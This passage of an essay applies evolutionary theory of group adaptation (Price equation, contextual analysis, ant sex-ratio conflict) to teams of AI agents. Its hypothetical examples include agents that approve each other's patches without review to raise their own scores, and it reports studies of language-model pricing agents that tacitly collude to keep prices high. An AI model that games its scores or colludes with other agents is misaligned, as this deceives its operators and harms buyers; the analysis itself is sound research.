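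*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the result to insect colonies in which one queen reproduces and the workers are sterile. All six links hold for these colonies, but selection can act on any effect workers' genes have on the colony's behavior only if the workers are at least slightly related to the queen, because otherwise nobody passes those genes on. If workers can lay eggs of their own, selection operates inside the colony and all six links fail.

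### Objections to the condition

Gardner and Grafen acknowledge that no real species is completely free of selection within groups. They argue that theories of individual adaptation also rest on idealised assumptions, and that it is reasonable to speak of group adaptation wherever selection within groups has a negligible effect. That seems fair, but it replaces an exact condition with a judgement about what is negligible.

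Sober and Wilson object that Gardner and Grafen's framework treats individuals and groups unequally. In that framework, individual adaptations serve to maximise inclusive fitness, whatever the balance of selection within and between groups. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the reproduction of all its relatives, itself included, weighted by how closely related they are. Suppose every group consists entirely of altruists or entirely of selfish animals, and the altruistic groups win. No selection has taken place within any group, yet the framework still counts altruism as an individual adaptation. Sober and Wilson think this breaks a principle they attribute to Williams, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. They would call a trait a group adaptation when selection between groups dominated its evolution, and an individual adaptation when selection within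 groups did. When a trait is a compromise between the two, they leave open what to call it.

Their alternative is easier to apply to a single habit. To explain why reviewers approve patches at a glance, for example, one can ask which kind of selection mattered more for that habit. Predicting everything a team will do from what is good for the team requires the stricter condition, that internal selection be absent or nearly so, since any exception could be the behaviour that matters.

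Okasha and Paternotte (2012) raise a different objection in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*. They argue that the condition lets in some groups that are only herds of fleet deer. Aphids of a non-social species may live in clonal groups whose members do nothing for one another. If one group outlasts another, it is probably because its members are individually better adapted. All the links can hold for such groups, yet Williams would have called the benefit fortuitous, since he held that a group adaptation must have evolved because it benefited the group.

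To tell the cases apart, Okasha and Paternotte ask what would happen if someone introduced genetic variation into a group. Suppose one aphid received a worse version of some gene. If it then reproduced less than its groupmates, the members had been doing equally well only because they were alike. If all members still had equal success, some mechanism must be keeping their success equal. Okasha and Paternotte call the first case identical fates and the second a common fate, and they count only a common fate as grounds for group adaptation.

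They also question whether being a clone is what matters. Clones can have unequal success, for instance if some receive more help than others. If "no scope for selection" means that no gene now in the population will change in frequency, unequal success doesn't break the links. Grafen's earlier papers used a stronger meaning, that no gene that *could* be in the population would change in frequency either. Under that meaning, unequal clones fail links 1 and 3, because a gene that the more successful members happened to carry would spread if it existed. Equal success within each group then guarantees the links, whether or not the members are genetically identical. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the two meanings, but the choice makes a large difference for AI agents.

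### What the condition implies for copies of one model

The condition applies to whatever a selecting process copies or changes, which is often something other than a model's weights. Thirty copies of one model therefore don't automatically meet it, even though they share weights as the members of a perfect clone share genes, and we can't assume that the good of the team explains whatever they do together.

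Suppose the software firm scores its thirty agents separately, shuts down the lowest scorer each week and starts a fresh copy in its place. Every copy has the same weights, so there is no selection. Now suppose that each agent keeps notes on how to do its job, and that the firm gives every new copy the notes of the current top scorer. Although the agents are still clones in their weights, their notes differ and the firm copies some notes more than others, so there is selection inside the team. An instruction to approve agent 12's patches without review, because agent 12 does the same in return, could spread through the notes while the product gets worse.

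Training can produce the same conflict without any notes. Suppose a trainer runs thirty copies together, scores each run separately and adjusts the weights to make the actions of high-scoring runs more likely. The runs start with identical weights, but a model's choices are partly random, so some reviewers check a patch and others approve it without checking. If approving without checking gets a reviewer a higher score, the next version of the model will do it more often, even if the team's output suffers. These runs are like Okasha and Paternotte's clones with unequal success. The stronger meaning of "no scope for selection" concerns variants that might exist, and in training the random differences between runs supply them. The parallel is imperfect, since all thirty runs feed into one new set of weights and none leaves descendants of its own. Even so, quick approval persists here because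 it raises the score of the single run.

The trainer could instead give every run the team's total score. This resembles suppressed competition, because no run can score higher than its teammates, and an action becomes more likely only when it goes with a high team score. It also brings back the problem with link 4. Careful reviewing might raise the team's score only if the agents that write patches start explaining their changes. In that case, a run that tries careful reviewing alone gains nothing for the team, so the trainer's method won't reinforce careful reviewing. People can avoid this problem by rewriting the whole team's instructions at once. Twyman and Gardner do something similar for animals. They introduce improved groups fully formed, as if by migration, and suggest that this would restore the missing links.

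Even a shared score is not enough if the teams don't vary. If a firm runs ten teams with the same weights, notes and instructions, and shuts down whichever has the worst month, it only removes an unlucky team. Because the copies are identical, there can be no selection between teams or within them. For team-level selection to shape a habit, the teams have to differ in something that affects their results and that the firm carries over to the teams it starts next.

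If we compare an AI team to an insect colony, a run that ends when its task is done is like a sterile worker, and the stored weights are like the queen. Selection can act on what the run does because of its weights, since the stored copy has the same weights, but not on what it learns during the task and loses at the end, however useful that was to the team. A run that can write into the instructions of later runs is more like a worker that lays eggs. If such runs differ in what they write, and some of their additions last longer than others, selection acts within the team again.

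History matters as well as the present arrangement. A company may have trained its model on solo tasks, where graders preferred code with clear comments. When a firm later puts thirty copies on a team, the comments help every other agent. That benefit is a side effect, like the soil's benefit from worms, because the model writes clear comments for a reason unrelated to teams. Switching to a shared team score now would not change why the habit arose, although it might help explain why it survives further training.

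Biologists can usually only imagine Okasha and Paternotte's test, but a firm could carry it out. It could instruct one reviewer in a team to check every patch properly, then compare how that reviewer and its teammates fare. If the careful reviewer alone scores lower and gets replaced, the agents had been doing equally well only because they behaved alike. If the firm keeps or drops the team as a unit whatever the one reviewer does, the agents share a common fate, so quick approval may persist because it is good for the team. If the firm scores agents partly as individuals and partly as a team, selection acts at both levels, and the outcome depends on the relative strength of each.

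## Formal models that separate the good of a team from the good of its members

Selection among teams can favour a habit even when selection within each team disfavours it. In 1972 George Price published an equation that measures the two effects separately. Biologists use it for animals and genes, but it applies to anything that leaves copies in unequal numbers, including the instructions of AI agents.

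### The two-level Price equation

Suppose the software firm puts eight agents into two teams of four, and some have an instruction to share their notes with teammates. Every agent starts with a payoff of 2 points. It gains 1 point for each sharer in its team, including itself, because notes save everyone work. It loses 2 points if it shares, because writing up notes takes time. Team A has three sharers and team B has one.

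| | Sharer's payoff | Non-sharer's payoff | Team total | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (three sharers) | 3 | 5 | 14 | 3.5 |
| Team B (one sharer) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2.5 |

An agent that starts to share gives up 2 points, and each of the four team members, including the agent, gains 1. The team's total rises by 2, while the agent's own payoff falls by 1.

The firm now replaces all its agents with copies of them. If it copies each agent in proportion to that agent's payoff, sharers fall on average from 50 percent of agents to 41.7 percent, because they hold 10 of the 24 points. If it copies whole teams in proportion to their average payoff, it makes 14 copies of team A for every 10 of team B, and sharers rise to 54.2 percent.

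Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, gives the two-level equation in a form that accounts for both results:

*w̄* Δ*ḡ* = cov(*W*, *G*) + E[cov(*w*, *g*)]

Here *g* is 1 for an agent that shares and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average *ḡ* is the proportion of sharers, and Δ*ḡ* is the change in that proportion. The number of copies an agent leaves is proportional to *w*, whose average is *w̄*. *G* and *W* are the averages of *g* and *w* within a team. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to be high together. The first term on the right compares teams, and it is positive if teams with more sharers leave more copies. The second term is the covariance within each team, averaged over the teams, and it is negative if sharers leave fewer copies than their teammates.

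When the firm copies agents by their own payoff, *w* is that payoff and its mean is 3. Team A is 0.25 above the mean in sharing and 0.5 above it in payoff, and team B is equally far below on both, so the between-team term is 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.125. The covariance inside each team is −0.375. The two terms sum to −0.25, and dividing by 3 shows that sharing falls by 8.3 percentage points. When the firm copies whole teams, each member's *w* is its team's average payoff. The within-team term is then zero because no member can be copied more than a teammate. The between-team term is still +0.125, so sharing rises by 4.2 points.

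A sharer adds 2 points to its team's total under both rules. This benefit alone does not determine whether sharing spreads or declines, so it cannot by itself explain why sharing persists.

The Price equation also can't predict the outcome until somebody specifies how the firm makes its copies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that it is an identity, true of any two populations because of how its terms are defined. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child who doesn't yet know the game needs to be told this, and that the equation is valuable as a definition of selection.

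Price's full equation has one more term, for differences between an agent and its copies. The term is zero here because the copies are exact. But suppose the firm copies agents according to their own payoffs and then edits one in seven of the non-sharing copies so that they share. The editing contributes +0.25, which cancels the −0.25 from selection, and sharing stays at 50 percent. If the firm edits the copies because shared notes save it money, the firm is the beneficiary, even though selection among its agents works against sharing.

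How the firm assigns agents to teams matters too. Lehtonen shows that the between-team term is proportional to (*b* − *c*)*R* and the within-team term to −*c*(1 − *R*), where *R* is the fraction of the variation in sharing that lies between teams. The terms sum to *bR* − *c*. In this example, the cost *c* of sharing is 2 and the benefit *b* that a sharer spreads over its team is 4, so under copying by own payoff, sharing spreads only if *R* exceeds one half. With three sharers in one team and one in the other, *R* is one quarter, about what random assignment to teams of four would produce.

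If the firm put all four sharers in team A, *R* would be 1. Each sharer would get 4 points and each non-sharer 2, and sharing would rise to 66.7 percent. The within-team term would be zero, so the whole rise would appear in the between-team term. But the firm would still be copying agents by their own payoffs, and sharers would leave more copies because each had scored higher. Copying whole teams would also have raised sharing to 66.7 percent. An investigator with only these numbers could not tell whether the agents' payoffs or the team's had sustained sharing.

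### When a team does well because its members do

The between-team term can be positive even if no agent affects another. In Williams's herd of fleet deer, for example, fast deer raise the herd's average without helping one another.

Some of the firm's agents might run extra tests on their own code, which earns each of them 1 point and doesn't affect anyone else. If team A has three testers and team B has one, and agents are copied according to their own payoffs, the between-team term is +0.0625 and the within-team term is +0.1875. The equation attributes a quarter of the increase in testing to differences between teams, even though team membership has no effect on payoffs. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, call such collections pseudo-groups. An investigator could create one by dividing a list of agents arbitrarily.

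Contextual analysis, a method that biologists took from the social sciences, handles this case better. It fits an equation that predicts each agent's *w* from two things at once, the agent's own *g* and its team's average *G*. For testing, the result is *w* = 2 + *g*. The team's average has a coefficient of zero, so the method credits all of the increase to individuals. For sharing under copying by own payoff, the result is

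*w* = 2 − 2*g* + 4*G*.

The −2 is the gap between a sharer and a non-sharer in the same team, and the 4 is what an agent would gain if its team went from no sharers to all sharers. Multiplying each coefficient by the variance of its trait (0.25 for *g* and 0.0625 for *G*) gives an individual part of −0.5 and a team part of +0.25. The total is −0.25, as before, but Price's equation divided it into −0.375 and +0.125.

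The two methods divide the total differently because they use different definitions of group selection. In Price's equation, it means that groups differ in success, while in contextual analysis it means that an individual's success depends on the kind of group it belongs to. Gardner objects that the second definition doesn't describe group selection in any traditional sense, since the individual is still what selection acts on.

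His objection is strongest when teams cannot differ in success. Suppose the firm gives every team the same number of places in the next round, and testers win places only from their own teammates, so that *w* = 2 + *g* − *G*. Every team then averages exactly 2, and the between-team term in Price's equation is zero. Contextual analysis still gives a team part of −0.0625, because an agent does worse when its teammates are good. Biologists call this soft selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha preferred contextual analysis in most cases but Price's equation in this one. Bourrat (2016) argues that neither separates the causes correctly here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single method is generally accepted.

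Contextual analysis also fails when all members of a team are alike, which is common among copies of one model. If every agent in team A shares and none in team B does, an agent's own sharing always equals its team's average, so no calculation can separate their effects. Shelton and Michod met this problem with volvocine algae, some of which live as single cells and others in small colonies. A colony grows from one cell, so its cells are nearly identical. To solve this problem, Shelton and Michod asked how well a cell would have done on its own, which they call its counterfactual fitness. They assume that only selection on groups can give cells traits that make them worse at living alone.

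Researchers usually have to use a model to work out how an alga would do alone, but a firm can run an agent by itself. A lone tester would get 3 points where a lone non-tester gets 2, so testing benefits an agent even without a team. A lone sharer would get only 1 point where a lone non-sharer gets 2, so when a team of sharers does well, the explanation must include what they do for one another. The trial doesn't show whether the firm copies agents based on their individual scores or copies whole teams.

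Martins and Nomura (2026) make the same point about the whole family of methods in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies. The algebra alone does not show whether a between-group term represents selection on groups, because that depends on the process that produced the numbers. For the firm's agents, at least, this process is often on record, because somebody wrote the rule for which agents to copy.

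### Rewards that rise with the operator's objective

An operator can change the payoffs as well as the copying rule. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how to do this in a 2001 paper, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. They assumed that a designer has an objective for a whole system and that each agent in it learns to increase its own reward. The designer must choose the agents' rewards so that their learning also advances the objective.

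Suppose the firm's objective is the total payoff of both teams, which is currently 24. If every agent learns from its own payoff, each learns not to share, because that gains it a point, and the total drops to 16. If all of them shared, the total would be 32.

Wolpert and Tumer's main requirement was that when one agent alone changes its action, its reward rises if and only if the objective rises. They called rewards that meet this requirement "factored". The simplest way to meet it is to give every agent the whole objective as its reward, but then an agent has trouble learning what its own action did. Each of the eight agents adds 2 to the total when it starts to share, but if others stop sharing at the same time, its reward may still fall. With hundreds of agents, an agent's own effect is almost impossible to detect.

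Their remedy was to reward each agent with the difference between the objective's actual value and the value it would have had if that agent had taken some standard action or been absent. They named one version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The subtracted part doesn't depend on what the agent does, so when the agent changes its action, its reward and the objective change by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of the noise from other agents. In the sharing example, with not sharing as the standard action, a sharer's reward is 2 and a non-sharer's is 0, whatever the others do. Wolpert and Tumer reported that these rewards could improve a system's performance by orders of magnitude compared with giving every agent the whole objective. To use them, though, the designer must be able to work out what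 would have happened otherwise.

Such a method is needed because what is good for the agents is not automatically good for the operator. Even a reward that meets the requirement perfectly does not make their gains the same. Suppose a warning about a bug is worth 10 points to the firm, however many agents post it. If one agent posts the warning, the firm and the agent each gain 10. If two agents post it, the firm still gains 10, but each agent's reward for posting is 0, because the warning would have appeared without that agent. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own action, so the incentives work as intended, but the firm has gained from the warnings and the agents haven't. The requirement concerns the direction in which the two measures move when one agent changes its action, and does not imply that agents are well rewarded whenever the system does well.

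The benefits to the agents and to the firm also sustain a habit in different ways. Training reinforces sharing because sharing raises the agents' rewards. The firm's gain can matter indirectly, if the firm chose the reward formula, or keeps it, because sharing is profitable. An investigator can check this by seeing whether the firm revises the formula once sharing starts to lose it money.

### Treating a group as one agent

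*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact test of when a group behaves coherently enough to justify attributing a goal to the whole. A group passes if a model containing a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if conditions changed. The result does not depend on what the members think or intend.

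The test starts with a detailed model of the group, which records how each member's policy depends on the rest of the system. The investigator then builds a simpler model, in which one agent replaces the group, and a dictionary that translates interventions and outcomes from the detailed model into the simpler one. The simpler model passes if, for every intervention the dictionary covers, its prediction for the translated intervention matches the translated prediction of the detailed model. A utility here is any rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The group counts as an agent with a given utility if the single agent in the simpler model always responds in the way that maximizes that utility's expected value.

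Their main example is the actor-critic method, a common way of training an AI system by reward, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. In their model, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. Neither part has the reward itself as its utility, yet anyone watching would say that the pair pursues reward.

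Suppose there are two actions and two states of the world. The first action leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7; otherwise they lead to state 0. State 1 brings a reward with probability 0.9, and state 0 with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the first action and 0.66 for the second, so the actor chooses the second. If the two states swap reward probabilities, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor changes to the first action. A single agent that maximised expected reward would choose the same action as the actor in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all values of the probabilities, so the pair passes the test as one agent whose utility is the reward. This also explains why the system has an incentive to influence the state of the world, which a standard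 method for finding incentives misses when it considers the actor and the critic separately.

Agents that share a goal can still fail the test. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and have the same utility, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither can raise the utility by changing only its own choice, so the single-agent model makes a wrong prediction. For the same reason, a team with a shared score can fail to adopt careful reviewing. If each agent assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, the pair would pass.

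Groups can also come close to passing. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When countries used a voting scheme that gives citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully and maximises their combined utility, the prediction error was 95 percent lower than for a forecast that ignored the changes. When each country adopted its median vote, the error was 89 percent lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9 percent worse than that forecast.

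Passing the test can mean very little if the investigator may choose any utility. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility, which gives every outcome the same number, fits any behaviour. Every action is equally good by that measure, so the model makes no real predictions about what a team will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two situations. This excludes a team that always does the same thing, but it doesn't exclude a constant utility. A team that reviewed patches carefully on Mondays and carelessly on Tuesdays, for no reason connected with results, would still qualify. An investigator also needs a utility that rules out some of the things the team might have done.

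Even an informative utility that fits perfectly doesn't show that the group benefits. In the actor-critic example, the utility is the reward, and whoever set up the system decided what earns it. If clicks on advertisements earn the reward, the pair acts as one agent that maximises clicks, and the company selling the advertisements gains. Similarly, in the voting results, the median vote makes a country fairly predictable as a single agent but can leave a large minority much worse off, and a utility fitted to the country's choices need not reflect that minority's loss.

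The test also doesn't show why the behaviour persists. Gardner and Grafen also modelled a group as an agent, but they fixed its utility in advance as the group's reproductive success, so a good fit was some evidence about why the group has its traits. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the utility open, and they note that their models describe settled behaviour and don't naturally cover the learning that led to it. Suppose the firm's reviewers and patch writers together act exactly like one agent that maximises the number of patches accepted each week. The firm may be about to shut the team down because so many of those patches are faulty. The team would then be raising its fitted utility while shortening its own time in use. The habit of quick approval could still persist because of each reviewer's separate score.

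## Animal studies that test whom a trait serves

Biologists have two ways to test whose benefit maintains an animal trait. They can select which whole groups to keep and see whether the trait changes in response. Or they can find a trait on which two parties' interests differ, work out what would be best for each, and compare both predictions with what the animals do.

### Selecting whole populations and whole cages

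In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) kept flour beetles in separate populations and selected among the populations every 37 days, for more adults in one treatment and for fewer in another. He also checked how selection among individual beetles affected population size. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level*, a later study of two flour beetle species, cites Wade's 1977 report as finding a significant response to group selection for population size.

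In the treatment that favoured small populations, the populations were what Lloyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls interactors, because selection acted on each as a whole. But if we measure a population's success by its number of adults, the favoured populations were the worst off, and their only gain was a better score by Wade's rule. So a feedback path can run through whole groups and still preserve a trait that is bad for them by an obvious measure.

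Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, later reviewed the laboratory experiments on group selection. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every experiment, even when selection within groups opposed it. This is good evidence that groups can respond to selection, but much weaker evidence about how often wild populations undergo such selection, because the experimenters decided which groups continued.

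The best-known practical application is to laying hens. Hens caged together can injure and kill one another by pecking, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reports on a line of White Leghorns that he began selecting in 1982. He caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper of the same title on the hens' behaviour, give the selection criteria as survival and egg production.

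Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 percent to 8.8 percent, with most of the improvement coming by the third generation. The number of eggs per hen housed, which counts hens that died during the year, rose from 91 to 237. The average hen laid faster, going from 52 eggs per hundred days to 68, and average survival rose from 169 days to 348. At the old rate of laying, 348 days would have produced about 181 eggs, so more than half of the increase came from hens living longer.

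The breeder, the cage and the average hen all gained. Muir thought the improvements could be profitable, the cages produced more eggs, and far fewer hens died. The cage's gain helps explain the change because Muir chose families by how their cages performed. The hens' survival also helps explain it, since a dead hen lays no eggs and makes her family less likely to be chosen. The breeder's profit is a weaker explanation here, because Muir was following an experimental rule and might well have kept choosing the best cages even if egg prices had collapsed. A commercial breeder who would have stopped when prices collapsed has a better claim to be the beneficiary.

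Muir compared the selected hens with an unselected line housed one to a cage, which had a mortality of 9.1 percent. The selected hens survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone, and Muir suggested that trimming their beaks would not reduce deaths further. This comparison doesn't show that he had to select whole cages. A better test of that would add a second line, housed in the same shared cages, with each hen selected for her own laying. Housing hens by family also made cage mates more alike than hens picked at random, which puts more of the variation between groups in the Price equation.

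Changing the level of selection can show that a group's results can sustain a habit, but not what sustained the old habit before the intervention. If the software firm starts copying whole teams and careful reviewing spreads, the managers will have learned how to get careful reviews, but not why their agents used to approve patches at a glance. The method also can't separate parties that gain together, as the breeder and the hens did.

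A trait that pleases breeders can harm the animal. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa identify pleasing people as the proper function of the bulldog's flat face, but the shortened skull that comes with it crowds the dog's airways, and many bulldogs have trouble breathing. Because a longer muzzle would benefit the dog, the muzzle's shape is better evidence about the beneficiary than a healthy coat, which suits both dog and owner. Harm alone doesn't show that a trait serves people, since some large breeds are prone to bad hips, which please no one. In the bulldog's case, we also know what the breeders were selecting for.

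### Two predictions for ants

Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, found a conflict of interest between an ant queen and her daughters, the workers. The queen lays the eggs and the workers feed the young, some of which become new queens and males that leave to mate. The colony has to divide its food between the new queens and the males, and the numerical ratio that is best for the workers' genes differs from the one that is best for the queen's.

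The difference comes from how ants inherit genes. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of genes, one from each parent. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have a single set, from their mother. A father therefore passes all his genes to every daughter. If a worker carries a particular gene, her full sister has a 3/4 chance of also carrying it, and her brother has a 1/4 chance. The queen's relatedness to both her daughters and her sons is 1/2.

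A colony's return on food also depends on what other colonies are doing. The more a population invests in one sex, the less each further unit yields, because more individuals of that sex are competing for the same share of the next generation. Let *F* be the population's total investment in females and *M* its total investment in males. The return per unit is then proportional to relatedness divided by *F* or *M*, and there is no advantage in shifting food from one sex to the other when the two returns are equal:

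- For the workers, 0.75/*F* = 0.25/*M*, so *F* = 3*M*.
- For the queen, 0.5/*F* = 0.5/*M*, so *F* = *M*.

The workers do best when the population invests three times as much in females as in males, and the queen does best when it invests equally in both. These ratios hold if each colony has one queen who mated once and lays all the eggs, and if mating is random.

Trivers and Hare took counts of males and new queens from excavated nests and multiplied them by the dry weight of each sex. They did the same for insects in which the conflict should be absent. The table gives the investment in females for each unit invested in males.

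| Insects | Who rears the young | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants with one queen (21 species) | The queen's daughters | 3 if workers control it, 1 if the queen does | 3.45 |
| Slave-making ants (2 species) | Captured workers of other species | 1 | 1.00 |
| Solitary bees and wasps, natural nests | The mother alone | 1 | 1.07 |
| Termites (9 species) | Workers of both sexes | 1 | 1.62 |

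All 21 ant species invested more in females, with female-to-male ratios from 1.57 to 8.88. In five of the six species with the best data, the ratio was between 2.99 and 4.14. In the sixth, a leafcutting ant, workers seemed to lay some of the male eggs. That lowers the best ratio for workers to 1.94, and the observed ratio was 1.59.

The slave-making ants are the most persuasive part of the comparison. These ants steal young workers from other species, and the captives rear the brood of a queen they are not related to. The captives have nothing to gain from favouring either sex, so the queen should get the equal investment in males and females that suits her, and she does. One of the slave-makers mostly captures workers of a species that invests about three times as much in females as in males when it raises its own young. The comparison included only two slave-making species, and they are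 closely related, so they hardly count as two independent tests.

### Criticisms and better tests

The measurements were rough, as Trivers and Hare acknowledged. Dry weight is a poor guide to the resources needed to raise an animal. A study of energy use in one ant species suggested that raising females took about three-quarters of the energy their weight implied, which would lower the species' ratio from 2.98 to 2.25. Solitary bees that nested in holes drilled by a researcher had a ratio of 2.11 by dry weight but 1.28 by the size of the cells in which the young developed. The termite data were too thin to support or contradict the theory. One prediction seems to have failed. A bumblebee that takes over other species' nests, and has the host workers help rear its young, should have invested equally in both sexes, but it invested about twice as much in females. Trivers and Hare warned that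 these weights were hard to compare with those of other bumblebees, because collectors had caught the females in autumn, before hibernation used up their reserves.

Other critics questioned the two predictions. Alexander and Sherman (1977), in *Local Mate Competition and Parental Investment in Social Insects*, listed complications that included queens mating with several males, unmated females laying eggs, and related males competing for mates. The last is a particular problem for the test. If brothers compete for the same females, extra sons mostly take matings from one another, so the queen also benefits from producing more daughters. In that case, a surplus of females does not show that the workers' interests prevailed over the queen's. Bulmer and Taylor (1981), in *Worker-Queen Conflict and Sex Ratio Theory in Social Hymenoptera*, questioned the argument that workers must win the conflict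 because they control the care of the young.

Biologists later made a better comparison, between colonies of the same species in the same place. When a queen has mated with several males, many of her workers are only half-sisters, so they have less reason to favour females. The number of mates doesn't change the queen's relatedness to her sons and daughters. If the workers control the investment, colonies whose queen mated once should specialise in females and the others in males. Neither the queen's interest nor general competition between brothers predicts that pattern.

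Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, found that sex ratios split among colonies as predicted in 19 of the 25 species or populations studied. When they combined published measurements from seven species of ants and bees, differences in the workers' relatedness to the two sexes explained 20.9 percent of the variation in sex ratio among colonies. Differences in the number of queens, which also affect relatedness, explained about 5 percent across 15 species, but this result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for possible unpublished studies. Workers often shift the sex ratio in their own favour, but most of the variation has other causes.

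### Was it good for the colony?

The biologist E. O. Wilson and the mathematician Martin Nowak proposed that investing more in females than in males benefits the whole ant colony. Male ants are much smaller than new queens, so equal investment would produce many more males than queens. Most males get one chance to mate, so on this view the extra males would be wasted. The queen and workers would then share an interest in raising equal numbers of each sex, which requires investing more in females.

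*Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory* (Bourke, 2015) replies that such an arrangement would not last if the queen controlled it. Suppose that raising a new queen takes twice the resources of raising a male, and that every colony raises equal numbers of each. A mother who raises one fewer daughter can raise two more sons, and each son will, on average, mate as often as the daughter would have. Mothers who produce extra sons will therefore leave more descendants, until there are two males for every female. At that point half the males never mate, but no mother can do better by raising fewer of them. Selection on mothers therefore does not produce the sex ratio that would avoid waste for the colony.

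The workers' behaviour also counts against a shared interest. In one ant species, queens controlled how many male eggs they laid, and workers responded by destroying some of the male young. Wilson and Nowak saw no reason to assume that this harmed the queen or the colony. Bourke points out that it lowers the colony's total output, and that theory explains why the workers would benefit anyway. He also cites experiments in which researchers altered the workers' relatedness to the brood and investment shifted in the predicted direction. These experiments are stronger evidence than the original survey because they change one party's interest directly. Bourke's conclusion is less one-sided than that of Trivers and Hare, since he finds evidence that both queens and workers have some control and regards many ratios as compromises between them.

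Trivers and Hare avoided the fault that Elster found in Marxist theories of the state, because they specified what would suit each party before looking at the ant ratios. But comparing interests works only where they differ. If workers laid all the male eggs, an equal division between the sexes would be best for both the queen and the workers that lay no eggs, so finding one would not show which of them it served. A party may also have an interest it cannot act on. Workers are born after their queen has mated and may be unable to tell how many mates she had, so they could fail to adjust the sex ratio because of ignorance rather than the queen's control.

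At the software firm, an investigator could first work out the best review length for each candidate beneficiary. Suppose the firm makes the most money when reviewers spend ten minutes on a patch, the team gets the most patches accepted at four minutes, and a reviewer scored on completed reviews does best at one. Reviews of about a minute would suggest that the reviewers' scores explain the length, although the model might also have learned to be brief somewhere else. Six-minute reviews would be harder to interpret, because they could be a compromise between the firm's interest and the reviewers'. The firm could then borrow an idea from the research on slave-making ants and bring in reviewers whose scores don't depend on how many reviews they finish. If those reviewers took longer while the others did not change, the scores would be the best explanation of the one-minute reviews.

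## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Trivers and Hare had to infer from genetics what would benefit an ant queen and her workers. An experimenter who sets up a group of AI agents decides what earns each agent points, so there is little doubt about which agents scored more. Finding out whether any agent's score keeps the behaviour going requires a further test, which many experiments don't include.

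### Pricing agents that keep prices high

When two firms sell similar products, each can win customers by undercutting the other, although both would earn more if neither did. Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices up. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication, usually because each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own prices. The competitive level here is the price at which neither firm could earn more in the current period by changing only its own price.

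In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs can reach such prices by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the profit each price will eventually bring and gradually favours the prices with the highest estimates. After long training, the programs charged more than the competitive price. When a rival cut its price, they lowered theirs, then gradually raised them again over several periods. The feedback path is clear here, because a program's profits change its estimates. But sceptics doubted that firms would use programs that took so long to train and that a rival could easily exploit.

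In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents each set prices for one firm over 300 periods. Language models need no extra training for this task. The researchers told each agent its firm's costs and asked it to maximise long-run profit. Each agent could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and it could leave notes for itself. The agents could not send each other messages, and the researchers did not suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was also an AI system.

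A formula simulated the buyers. The attractiveness of a firm's product at price *p* is *v* = exp(4(2 − *p*)), and firm 1 sells 100 × *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + 1) units. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The table applies the formula to three pairs of prices.

| Prices | Units sold by each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (the competitive level) | 47 | 22 |
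| Both charge 1.93 (best for the two together) | 36 | 34 |
| One cuts to 1.60, the other stays at 1.93 | 68 and 18 | 41 and 17 |

High prices are hard to maintain because a firm that undercuts its rival gains 7 in that period and halves the rival's profit (third row). Buyers have the most at stake. By economists' usual measure for this formula, moving from the first row to the second costs buyers about 39 and earns the two firms about 23 in total.

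Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. One repeated that the agent should protect long-run profit, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first instruction led to higher prices and to profits close to the maximum. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the price that would maximize the sellers' combined profit. These runs used GPT-4, a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues found the same tendency in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that chose how much of several goods to sell avoided competing by dividing the market, without instructions to cooperate.

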